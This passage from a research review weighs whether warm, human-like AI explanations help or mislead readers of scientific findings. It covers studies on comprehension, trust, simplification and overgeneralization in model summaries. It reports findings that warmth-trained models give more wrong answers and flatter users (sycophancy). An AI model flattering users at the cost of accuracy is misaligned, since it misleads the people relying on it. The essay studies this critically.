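Suppose an older model makes ten errors in 100 answers, and the reader catches eight because they are odd. The reader accepts two wrong answers. If a newer model makes only four errors but the reader catches just one, the reader accepts three wrong answers and is worse off with the more accurate model. If the newer model makes only one error, the reader is better off even without catching it. Ibrahim and colleagues offer no measurements showing which case is more common. Experiments with warm chatbots that give wrong answers can measure the share of errors that readers miss. If training a model to be warm also makes it less accurate, the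 number of errors rises too, and a warm tone becomes a sign of a less reliable model.

### Illusions that accuracy doesn't cure

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who trust AI tools as collaborators may come to believe they understand more about the world than they do. They write that neither building more sophisticated models nor preventing models from making things up will remove this risk.

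They describe three illusions. The first is Rozenblit and Keil's illusion of explanatory depth. A scientist whose AI tool predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may believe they understand it, although a model can predict well without resembling the process that produces the data. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are testing every possible hypothesis when they are testing only those suited to AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and its training data.

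The first illusion has the best experimental support. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, even when they had no basis for this. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. These effects can occur even when the source is correct.

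The other two illusions are forecasts about whole fields of science, and neither depends much on human-like style. The trust that worries Messeri and Crockett comes partly from the belief that machines are more objective than people. That belief is closer to Sundar's machine heuristic than to the appeal of a friendly voice. They suggest the risks may grow as tools become more convincingly human-like, but they don't test this.

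They don't oppose using AI in science. They see less risk in routine tasks such as writing emails, and in work within a scientist's own expertise, such as code that the scientist could have written with enough time.

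## The view that it depends, and what the dispute turns on

Some researchers take neither position. They think the same friendly sentence can help one reader and mislead another, depending on the reader's culture, what the reader wants to know, whether the text is an article or a chat, and how reliable the model is. On this view, general advice for or against a human-like style will be wrong in some cases.

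### What the effect might depend on

After a study in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* that any risk comes from how a design interacts with users' culture. They distinguish seeming human from seeming competent, since a reader may find a chatbot human-like and still doubt that it knows any medicine. They therefore expect human-like cues to raise trust only when people also think the system is capable and shares their goals.

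A single cue might even both raise and lower trust. A name and a voice make a machine seem like an agent with a will of its own. Such an agent can seem capable and kind, but also able to betray people, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust* points out.

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) argue that the effect of style depends on format. People expect a news article to be impartial and accurate, so words that stress a system's precision suit it. In a conversation, they notice whether the other side responds to them, so warmth matters more. If this is right, Sundar's machine heuristic and the social habits that Nass and Reeves described could both be real, the first stronger in articles and the second in chats. But Silva Luna and colleagues compared an article experiment with a chat experiment on a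 different topic, which they acknowledge could explain part of the difference.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) treat the task as what matters most in deciding when a model should be warm. They chose a direct tone for mathematics and law, a firm one where a model might flatter the user, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on the stakes instead. It recommends avoiding language that implies feelings or personal opinions, especially when people need information for important decisions, but doesn't assume that every use of "I" has the same effect.

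Many questions don't fit one category. Someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis and asks about survival rates needs a medical fact and probably some comfort. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) describe an "empathy paradox", in which the replies that comfort people most may also be the most likely to encourage misplaced trust. They too want the style to vary with the user and the task. But if the same sentence creates both the comfort and the risk, choosing a tone for each task won't separate them. Their study classified chatbot replies but didn't measure readers' reactions, so how often this happens is unknown.

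The conditional view also has a weakness, because "it depends" fits almost any result. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese traditions might make people more open to human-like machines. But when Japanese participants reacted badly to some human-like cues, the researchers suggested that familiarity with such machines had made people harder to please. Either explanation could be true, but they predict opposite reactions. Zhang, a researcher quoted in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, says trust depends on whether an AI "communicates in a way that feels appropriate for the situation." That claim is also hard to disprove unless someone says beforehand which tone is appropriate.

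In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, a survey about descriptions of AI products, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) concluded that anthropomorphism is an "aggregate concept" that may affect different groups differently. To test the conditional view, researchers have to separate the components of anthropomorphism and say what the effect depends on.

### The value of an answer

Some simple arithmetic helps with this. It needs five quantities:

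- p is the share of the model's answers that are right.
- a₁ is the share of right answers that the reader accepts.
- a₀ is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts.
- B is the benefit of acting on a right answer.
- C is the cost of acting on a wrong one.

Of all the answers, a share p·a₁ is both right and accepted, and each of these brings the reader B. A share (1−p)·a₀ is wrong and accepted, and each of these costs C. Rejected answers count as zero, so B and C measure the difference from what the reader would have done without the model. The average value of an answer is:

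V = p·a₁·B − (1−p)·a₀·C

Suppose a friendlier style raises both acceptance rates by the same amount, d. The value then changes by d·[p·B − (1−p)·C], which is positive only if:

p/(1−p) > C/B

The left side is the number of right answers the model gives for each wrong one, and the right side is the number needed to make up for acting on a wrong one. If acting on a wrong answer does five times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the style helps only if the model gives more than five right answers for every wrong one, an accuracy above about 83%.

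If B = 1, C = 5, a₁ = 0.7 and a₀ = 0.5, and the model is right 90% of the time, the value is 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.38. If the style raises both acceptance rates by 0.1, the value rises to 0.42, even though the reader accepts more wrong answers.

If the style also lowers the model's accuracy by 7.43 percentage points, the value falls to about 0.14. The 7.43 figure is the average rise in errors that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The table adds cases in which the style raises only a₁, and repeats the calculation for less serious and more serious mistakes.

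| Effect of the style | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| Both acceptance rates rise by 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.42 | −0.48 |
| Only a₁ rises by 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | −0.28 |
| Both rise by 0.1, accuracy falls by 7.43 points | 0.56 | 0.14 | −1.43 |
| Only a₁ rises by 0.1, accuracy falls by 7.43 points | 0.57 | 0.22 | −1.08 |

All of these numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Another model might lose more accuracy or none.

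If the style raises only a₁, it helps however harmful mistakes are, because the reader accepts more right answers and no more wrong ones. For that, the style has to help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make the reader more confident in every answer.

Accuracy matters more than acceptance in this example. With C = 5, losing just over one percentage point of accuracy cancels the gain from 0.38 to 0.42. After a loss of 7.43 points, a reader who still accepted half the wrong answers would have to accept about 99% of the right ones to get back to 0.38.

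The model in the earlier example is right 99% of the time about common drugs and 60% of the time about rare ones. With C = 5, a style that makes readers more willing to accept all its answers helps them with common drugs and harms them with rare ones.

### Cheap mistakes, costly mistakes and readers who can check

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) did a similar calculation for news in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, counting each accepted true item as +1 and each accepted false item as −1. They assumed that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, and that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. With false items so rare, getting people to reject all of them would do about as much good as getting them to accept one or two percentage points more of the reliable news. As long as mistakes are rare and do little harm, this favours the supporters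 of a human-like style, who worry that people will ignore correct findings.

Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out false claims that do extraordinary damage. They reply that a true claim could counter each false one, and that accepting it would do as much good as accepting the false one does harm. Their reply doesn't work for a reader who would have been fine with no answer. If a chatbot wrongly tells a healthy person to take a dangerous drug, the right answer would only have left that person healthy.

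The formula also gives a rejected answer no value, which suits readers who can't work out the answer themselves. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), a person who rejects the AI's answer solves the problem alone, is right with probability a and pays a cost λ in time or effort. If a right answer is worth 1 and a mistake costs β, the person should accept the AI's answer only if its chance of being right is at least:

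a − λ/(1 + β)

Whether a persuasive style helps can depend on the reader. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a mistake loses 5. A doctor working alone would be right 95% of the time but lose 0.3 points to the effort, so the doctor should accept only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. A patient who can't check the answer, and whose only alternative is to ignore it, should accept anything above about 83%. If the model is right 87% of the time, a style that persuades both to accept every answer helps the patient and harms the doctor.

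People can also accept an answer provisionally and then look further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to gather before acting. The advice also affects how much they gather, so it may improve or worsen the final decision. If a reassuring tone leads people to check less, they will probably catch fewer mistakes, which raises a₀.

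Part of the dispute is therefore about C/B, which experiments on style can't settle. Supporters tend to think of Margaret, who ignored a correct warning about her health, while critics tend to think of the lawyers who cited invented cases in a court filing. People who agreed on every experimental result could still disagree about which error matters more.

### Five questions for the evidence

The rest of the dispute comes down to five questions that experiments can answer.

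1. **Does comprehension rise?** A reader who understands a right answer can do more with it, which raises B, and may be better at spotting a wrong one, which lowers a₀. The supporters' case needs people to perform better after a human-like explanation than after an impersonal one that is just as plain. If people only feel that they understand better, the critics have the stronger case. A gain for beginners but not for experts would favour the conditional view.

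2. **Does trust rise?** Trust doesn't appear in the formula, because it matters only if it changes what people do. Supporters and critics both tend to expect it to rise, so a rise can't decide between them. If trust didn't change, both would lose part of their argument, though supporters could still point to better comprehension. If it rose in some countries or formats and fell in others, that would favour the conditional view, especially if researchers had predicted where.

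3. **Does acceptance rise for wrong answers too?** An experiment can answer this only if some of the model's answers are wrong. A rise in a₁ alone would favour the supporters, and a rise in a₀ alone would favour the critics. If both rose equally, the result would depend on accuracy and stakes, as the conditional view predicts. Even a larger rise in a₀ needn't do harm: with p = 0.9 and C = 5, the style still helps as long as a₀ rises less than 1.8 times as much as a₁. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance itself as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the AI and the human disagree.

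4. **Does the style lower accuracy?** If making a model warm also makes it wrong more often, p falls and readers lose before they have judged anything. This would be strong evidence for the critics. Shi and colleagues blame unsuitable training data for much of the lost accuracy, and if they are right, developers could keep the warmth and avoid most of the loss. That would help the supporters. If the loss appeared only in some models or tasks, it would favour the conditional view.

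5. **Can wording carry honest signals of confidence?** People often say "I'm sure" or "I'm only guessing", and a model that did so accurately would give readers a reason to treat its answers differently. Suppose the model with 90 right answers out of 100 sounds sure of 80 answers, of which 78 are right, and unsure of the other 20, of which 12 are right. With C = 5, a reader who accepts only the sure answers gets an average value of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for a reader who accepts everything. If models can do this and readers pay attention, the supporters have a good case for at least one human-like feature. If models sound equally sure when they are wrong, or readers ignore the doubts, the critics are right that the wording misleads. If the signals work only for some models or readers, the conditional view gains.

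## Do people understand findings better when an AI explains them in plain conversation?

Someone who has read an explanation may feel that they understand the finding, answer questions about it correctly, or use it to solve a new problem. One of these often happens without the others. Plain wording from a language model makes people feel that they understand more. It also often helps them answer questions, at least when the alternative is a text written for experts. Conversation may help further, but there is little evidence for this. Researchers have not shown that plain wording or conversation makes people better at using a finding, and one large set of studies suggests the opposite. These experiments changed the wording or the format, but none changed only the warmth or the pronoun, so we can't attribute any of the gains to a human-like manner.

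### Plain wording

The journal *PNAS* asks scientists to summarize each paper twice, in an abstract for specialists and in a "significance statement" for a wider readership. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared 34,584 such pairs and found that the statements were barely easier to read than the abstracts. On a standard measure of reading ease, where plain English scores about 60, the abstracts averaged 12.5 and the statements 13.0.

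Markowitz then had GPT-4 write 800 statements from the abstracts, following the journal's own instructions. On an index of simplicity that also counted common words and informal style, GPT-4's statements scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than the scientists' statements, which had scored only 0.31 higher than their own abstracts. But GPT-4's statements were still very hard to read, with a reading-ease score of 17.6.

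Markowitz tested whether the simpler versions helped by showing 250 people summaries of five papers each, some written by GPT-4 and some by the scientists. People rated their understanding of GPT-4's summaries about one point higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference in their multiple-choice scores was small enough to be due to chance. When they summarised the papers in their own words, their accuracy scores were about 28% higher after reading GPT-4's version.

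That last result is the main evidence for better comprehension, but the graders were GPT-4 and a related model, GPT-4o. They weren't told which version each person had read, but they may have given higher scores for phrases that readers had picked up from GPT-4. Markowitz also chose the pairs of summaries that differed most in their use of common words, so the benefit for a typical paper is probably smaller.

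The plain versions also changed what readers thought of the scientists. In an experiment with five pairs of summaries, 274 people rated the scientists as more credible (4.72 against 4.47 out of 7) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15), when GPT-4 had written the summary. With 20 pairs, the differences in credibility and trustworthiness were smaller and could have been due to chance, but the lower rating for intelligence remained.

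These ratings are weak evidence about trust in AI, because readers were asked about "the scientist who wrote this summary". Readers even thought GPT-4's text was more likely to have been written by a human. Nobody had asked the model to sound friendly, so plain words alone seem to have made the text feel more human.

The largest test of plain wording is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original passages, passages simplified by a version of Gemini, or both. They used 31 passages on six subjects and excluded people with a background in the subject they would read about. Each passage came with two five-option multiple-choice questions.

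Readers of the simplified passages answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The gain was much larger for biomedical papers (14.6 points) than for finance (5.5), aerospace and computing (3.8) or law (3.5). People who couldn't look back at the text did worse with both versions, but they still scored about four points higher with the simplified one.

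The gain on biomedical papers was measured with only five passages and ten questions. Scores on three of the questions rose by 38, 28 and 28 points, and these seem to account for nearly two thirds of the total gain. In the passage that improved most, "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" became damage to the lung tissue from emphysema, followed by a short definition of emphysema. Such a large gain is believable because a reader who doesn't know the word "parenchyma" can hardly answer a question about what happens to it. But other medical papers may have fewer sentences that depend on one unfamiliar word.

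People also felt more confident and found the task easier, by 0.24 and 0.33 points on five-point scales. Confidence rose significantly in five of the six subjects, including biology and literature, where Guidroz and colleagues don't highlight gains in right answers. They warn that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension. They also note that their readers were paid and had no particular interest in the passages. A patient reading about their own illness might try harder and gain more, or might understand the original anyway.

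This is good evidence that plain wording itself helps, because the rewritten passages had no conversation, persona or warmth. They did have added definitions, which an editor could put into any article.

Models have done less well than good human writers. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, gave 150 people without medical training plain summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts, some written by people and the rest by language models. The models' summaries scored as more readable on standard formulas, and readers generally rated the two kinds about equally. Yet readers answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. How much they could recall in their own words didn't differ significantly.

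The human summaries were shorter, which may have made the main points easier to find. The data are also noisy, because the comparison between human and machine summaries includes responses that failed the researchers' strict checks on attention and completion time, and only about a third of the complete responses passed. Still, the result fits with the other two studies, given what each used for comparison. Google compared its model's text with expert prose, and Markowitz used statements that were almost as hard to read as the abstracts. Guo and colleagues used summaries that people had written for the public, and the models' advantage disappeared.

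### Adding a conversation

A reader can ask a chatbot about whatever the summary left unclear. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people who had no medical training. They first read three plain summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and answered questions about them. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, then read a new summary tailored to those questions.

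Their average score rose from 9.03 to 9.83 out of 12. Twenty-seven people did better with the chatbot, 13 did worse and 10 did the same. This is a better result for AI than Guo and colleagues found against a similarly demanding standard, and the newer model may be part of the reason.

But conversation may not explain the improvement. Everyone read the Cochrane summaries first, so practice could have helped them with the later ones, although the researchers found no steady improvement within either half of the study. The new summaries differed from Cochrane's in length and style as well as in being personal. Readers also met much of the information twice, once in the chat and once in the summary. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 33 left before the end, so the results come from the more persistent readers.

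The 50 participants rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine questions about quality, including how well the summary matched their level of knowledge. These ratings were almost unrelated to how much people understood. In Guo and colleagues' study, however, people scored slightly better on the summaries they liked more. A high rating may therefore be weak evidence of understanding, but not enough to replace a test.

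Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, came closer to isolating the effect of conversation. They chose five facts about recycling and five about public transport, and gave each participant one set in an essay, a chat with a language model or a text-based adventure game. The chat and the game couldn't end normally until all five facts had come up. Everyone took a quiz a day later.

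People's impressions were again a poor guide to how much they had learned. Game players reported learning less than essay readers did, but scored higher on the quiz. The chatbot got the best ratings of the three formats and made the topic seem more important to people. But session length was more closely related to how people felt than to what they learned, so the chatbot's good ratings don't show that it taught them more.

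Even if people who used the chatbot did clearly better on the quiz, that wouldn't show whether the conversation or the chatbot's friendly manner was responsible. In one sample chat, it asks what a participant would do with the money saved and calls their plan to buy a laptop "awesome". The compliment adds warmth, but the question makes the participant think about the fact again, which may help them remember it even if the chatbot asks coldly. Separating the two effects would require a chatbot that asks the same questions without the compliments.

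Any gain from a chat may also wear off. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports how well people in India, Singapore and the United States told true claims from false ones a week after they got help with checking claims from a chatbot, a fixed text or a set of links. The effects of the text and the links had hardly changed. The chatbot's effect had declined, though a drop that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. In one analysis, the chatbot's effect fell in India, stayed level in Singapore and rose in the United States, but none of those changes was clearly more than chance.

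### Using what they learned

By Michie's standard, a multiple-choice quiz is a weak test of an explanation, because a reader can often match the words of the question to the words of the text. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two professors of marketing, gave people the more practical task of learning about a topic and then writing advice for a friend. Melumad's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025) describes their seven studies, which had more than 10,000 participants.

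In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or an ordinary Google search, with no time limit, to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and put less thought into the advice they then wrote, which was shorter, more generic and less factual.

The next experiment ruled out the possibility that Google had simply shown people more, by giving 1,979 people the same information either as a set of linked web pages or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In a third experiment, everyone used Google, but one group read its AI Overview, a model-written summary, instead of the ordinary results. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* that the web searchers again wrote longer and more original advice.

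infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 raters judged advice written by AI users less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice written by web search users, and were less willing to follow it. The raters didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic.

Melumad thinks the cause is effort. People who search the web have to open pages, compare them and put the pieces together, which helps them learn. People who read a model's summary skip these steps. Adding live links to the summary didn't help, because once people had an answer they weren't motivated to open the sources.

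These results are a problem for the idea that easier explanations are always better, but they have limits. Participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and no one was relying on it to grow a garden. They may have known more than they wrote, so the short advice could reflect low effort as well as shallow knowledge. The studies also compared a summary with a search, not a friendly summary with a dry one. The effect appeared with AI Overviews, which don't chat, so a human-like manner is unlikely to be the main cause.

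The people who learned from AI also reported learning fewer new things, so they seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. Based on the illusion of explanatory depth, we would expect them to report learning more.

The results are compatible with Google's trial of simplified passages. A person may understand nothing in a difficult medical paper without help, so a plain version helps them understand some of it. When someone already has several readable gardening websites, the summary mostly saves time. Melumad recommends AI for quick factual questions and a web search for learning something in depth.

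Few studies test whether people can use an explanation to solve new problems. The trial by Ai and colleagues did, and the language models' explanations made no significant difference. *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* (2026) also included questions that required people to apply what they had learned. Adding dynamic visual guidance to the slides improved immediate comprehension. A day later, people who had seen the guidance averaged 5.12 points out of 8, against 4.46 for those who hadn't, a difference just short of significance. The advantage was more evident in what people remembered than in what they could apply. The experiment tested the visual guidance, not the narrator's style, but it suggests that better presentation can help people remember a finding without helping them use it much.

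### What simplification loses

Suppose a large trial tests an imaginary drug called velarin. Among people who have already had a stroke, 8% of those taking velarin have another within a year, compared with 10% of those taking a placebo. Among people who have never had a stroke, 4% have one on velarin and 2% on the placebo. An accurate summary might read, "In people who had already had a stroke, velarin reduced the risk of another," while a simpler one would be "Velarin prevents strokes."

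The second sentence is easier to read, but it is false for anyone who has never had a stroke. A reader would probably feel they understood it. They would also pass a quiz on what velarin does if the answers came from the summary. But if a healthy 70-year-old asked them whether to take the drug, they would give advice that would double that person's risk of a stroke.

An explanation can be plain without making this mistake. "If you have had a stroke, velarin makes another less likely. If you haven't, it makes one more likely" is longer but just as plain. A chatbot could do better still by asking whether the person has had a stroke, which a leaflet can't do.

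Similar losses also occurred in the experiments that showed gains. Google's largest improvement came on a passage about the lungs, which originally called the disease "increasingly recognized". The simplified version describes it as "becoming more common", but doctors may recognise a disease more often without more people having it. The researchers' automatic check for lost and distorted claims missed this change. Their question was about damage to the lungs, so a reader could answer it correctly and still come away with a false belief about how the disease is spreading.

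Alavi and colleagues designed their experiment to give every participant the same facts, including that switching to public transport can cut a person's transport emissions "by up to 50%". In the sample chat, the model's friendly version left out "up to" and gave the reduction as 50%.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes:

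- a claim about the people studied becomes a claim about a whole group, so that "75% of patients improved" turns into "patients improve"
- the past tense becomes the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" turns into "the drug reduces pain"
- a result becomes a recommendation, so that "patients benefited" turns into "doctors should prescribe it"

The researchers used three prompts. One just asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows what percentage of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts made at least one of these changes. A dash means they didn't test that combination.

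| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

At most 7% of the summaries narrowed a broad claim, so when the models changed a claim's scope, they mostly widened it.

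Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model the researchers tested this way except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds across all the models combined. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they didn't test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did help. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, which is probably closer to what ordinary ChatGPT users get.

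Human experts did better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. University press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than the experts.

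Not all of these changes are errors. One trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more extra heartbeats, and the model's summary changed this to "does not". Most readers would take both versions to mean the same thing. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any widening of a claim and didn't judge whether the evidence supported the wider version, so their percentages are not error rates.

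Some of the changes could do harm, though. One study found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose and the 26 weeks. Like the velarin sentence, it gives readers an easy conclusion without the details they would need to apply it.

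All ten models are now out of date, and current ones may do better or worse. The closest later evidence is about how models judge broad claims, not how they summarise papers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated unqualified scientific conclusions more highly than both laypeople and scientists did. When asked how science should be reported, ChatGPT-5's answers favoured unqualified statements, while people's clearly didn't. A model with that tendency would probably keep dropping qualifiers unless its developers corrected for it.

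Simplifying a text can also add information that was not in the source. *FactPICO* (2024) found a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in summaries of medical trials. GPT-4 and Llama 2 added more false information than Alpaca, a model that simplified less.

Tailoring a summary to its reader may make it less accurate. Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write summaries with and without a first-person description of the reader. With the description, the share of simplified claims that the original abstract supported fell from 97.6% to 92.3%. The model also added explanations, such as definitions and background, and the share of these that the researchers could confirm from medical literature fell from 64.2% to 48.8%.

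Those last two figures probably overstate the number of errors. GPT-5.2 did the checking itself, using only five excerpts from the literature, so it would have marked some true explanations as unsupported. An analogy tailored to a particular reader is also less likely to appear in a medical paper than a standard definition is, which could explain part of the fall.

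## Does a human-like tone make people trust an AI more?

When researchers compare a more human-like chatbot with a plainer one, average trust usually differs little or not at all. The human-like version sometimes raises trust in one country or on one topic and lowers it in another. However, people who see a chatbot as human-like tend to trust it more.

### People who see ChatGPT as human-like

*Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans who used both ChatGPT and Google. All of them used Google daily, but 113 used ChatGPT daily and 60 used it only weekly or monthly. On five-point scales, the daily ChatGPT users rated it as more human-like (3.97 against 3.03) and more trustworthy (4.30 against 3.47) than the less frequent users did. They also agreed more strongly that they would prefer it to Google because it feels human-like, "even if it sometimes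 provides incorrect or misleading information" (3.52 against 2.72).

The survey can't show that people trust ChatGPT because it seems human. People who already trust it may use it more, and after months of daily conversation it may come to seem more like a person. The last answer also doesn't mean that these users would believe false information. Yazan and colleagues suggest that they may care less about accuracy in the chat because they can check the facts on Google.

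In an earlier experiment, *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans put 20 set questions to a simulated language model. The answers were identical except for the opening words, "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud. As in the survey, people who saw the system as more human-like rated it as more trustworthy. But neither "I" nor the voice changed its average trustworthiness rating, so the correlation doesn't by itself show that a human-like style causes trust.

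The voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate, while "I" had neither effect overall. With "I", people rated answers about medications as more accurate but answers about careers as less accurate. The researchers speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medications, but like someone giving a personal opinion on careers. They also suspect that many participants ignored an opening line they had to read 20 times. Current chatbots differ from a dry reference tool by much more than one pronoun, so later experiments have changed more of the style at once.

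### A chatbot named Alex

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, in two stages with 3,500 people in total. In the first stage, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food and cooking. The researchers wanted to know what makes a chatbot seem human, so they didn't vary its style yet. On a rating scale, 75% of people described it as conscious. But when they explained in their own words what had or hadn't seemed human, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

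The researchers used these answers to design the second stage, which had 400 people each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied the chatbot's design and its sociability separately, which gave four versions. The human-like design had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent) and a picture of a person, used slang and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like design had a picture of a robot and answered quickly in a neutral tone. A sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's personality, while an unsociable one kept to the facts.

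People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher than the least human-like one on a five-point scale of human-likeness, but they didn't rate it as more competent or intelligent.

To see whether people would act on their trust, the researchers used a trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that number, and the chatbot decided how many points to send back:

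final points = 100 − points sent + points returned

Someone who sends 60 of their 100 points keeps 40, and the chatbot receives 180. If it returns 90, the person finishes with 130 points. If it returns nothing, the person finishes with 40, which is 60 fewer than if they had sent nothing.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The human-like style did make people send more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations for the most human-like version.

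This is strong evidence about average trust, but the game measures whether people expect the chatbot to share points, which has more to do with its goodwill than its knowledge. The researchers had also told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, which it would do by returning nothing. Someone could sensibly send Alex no points and still believe what it said about cooking rice. However, people's stated trust didn't rise significantly overall either, and those questions included whether the chatbot's information was correct.

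Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, the human-like style raised people's stated trust and their wish to use the chatbot again. In Japan, both fell among people who used the version with the human-like design but not the sociability. That version combined slang and emojis with a cool, factual manner, which may have seemed inconsistent, so the result isn't evidence that Japanese users dislike warmth.

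These country results are much less certain than the overall ones. About 100 people in each country used each version, so the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would look significant by chance even if style had no effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. A designer could rely on the Brazilian and Japanese results only after another group had predicted them and then found them again.

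### Precise machines in the news

Learning about a scientific result is very different from chatting about favourite foods. Silva Luna and colleagues tested science communication directly in two experiments in Germany. In one, 862 people read a short news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Some versions of the article stressed the benefits and others the risks. The versions also differed in whether they described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm and empathetic), machine-like terms (precise and objective) or neither.

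Readers then rated their trust on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each description changed their ratings compared with an article that had the same emphasis but neither description.

| Description of the chatbot | Article stressing risks | Article stressing benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | −0.12 |

The machine-like description raised trust, as Sundar's machine heuristic predicts, but only when the article stressed risks. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that worried readers found the description reassuring, while readers of the positive article needed no reassurance. They had predicted that descriptions would help most in the positive article, so their explanation still needs a separate test.

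The rise of 0.28 points for the human-like description was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. But the two descriptions differed by only 0.20 points, so the experiment is better evidence that a reassuring description helps worried readers than that machine-like words work better than human-like ones. The result may help a journalist who writes about an AI, but it offers little guidance on how the AI itself should write, because these readers never saw anything the chatbot had written.

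### Kai and InfoBot

In the other experiment, 868 people used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm conversational style. Others talked to InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and gave concise, factual answers.

People felt more of a personal connection with Kai than with InfoBot, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but they didn't trust it more. Kai's average trust rating was 0.15 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the two chatbots seemed about equally credible and useful.

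Silva Luna and colleagues nevertheless report that Kai's human-like style had a positive indirect effect on trust of 0.26 points. The effect came through social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone who responds. People did not trust Kai more, though a reader could easily take the indirect effect to mean that they did.

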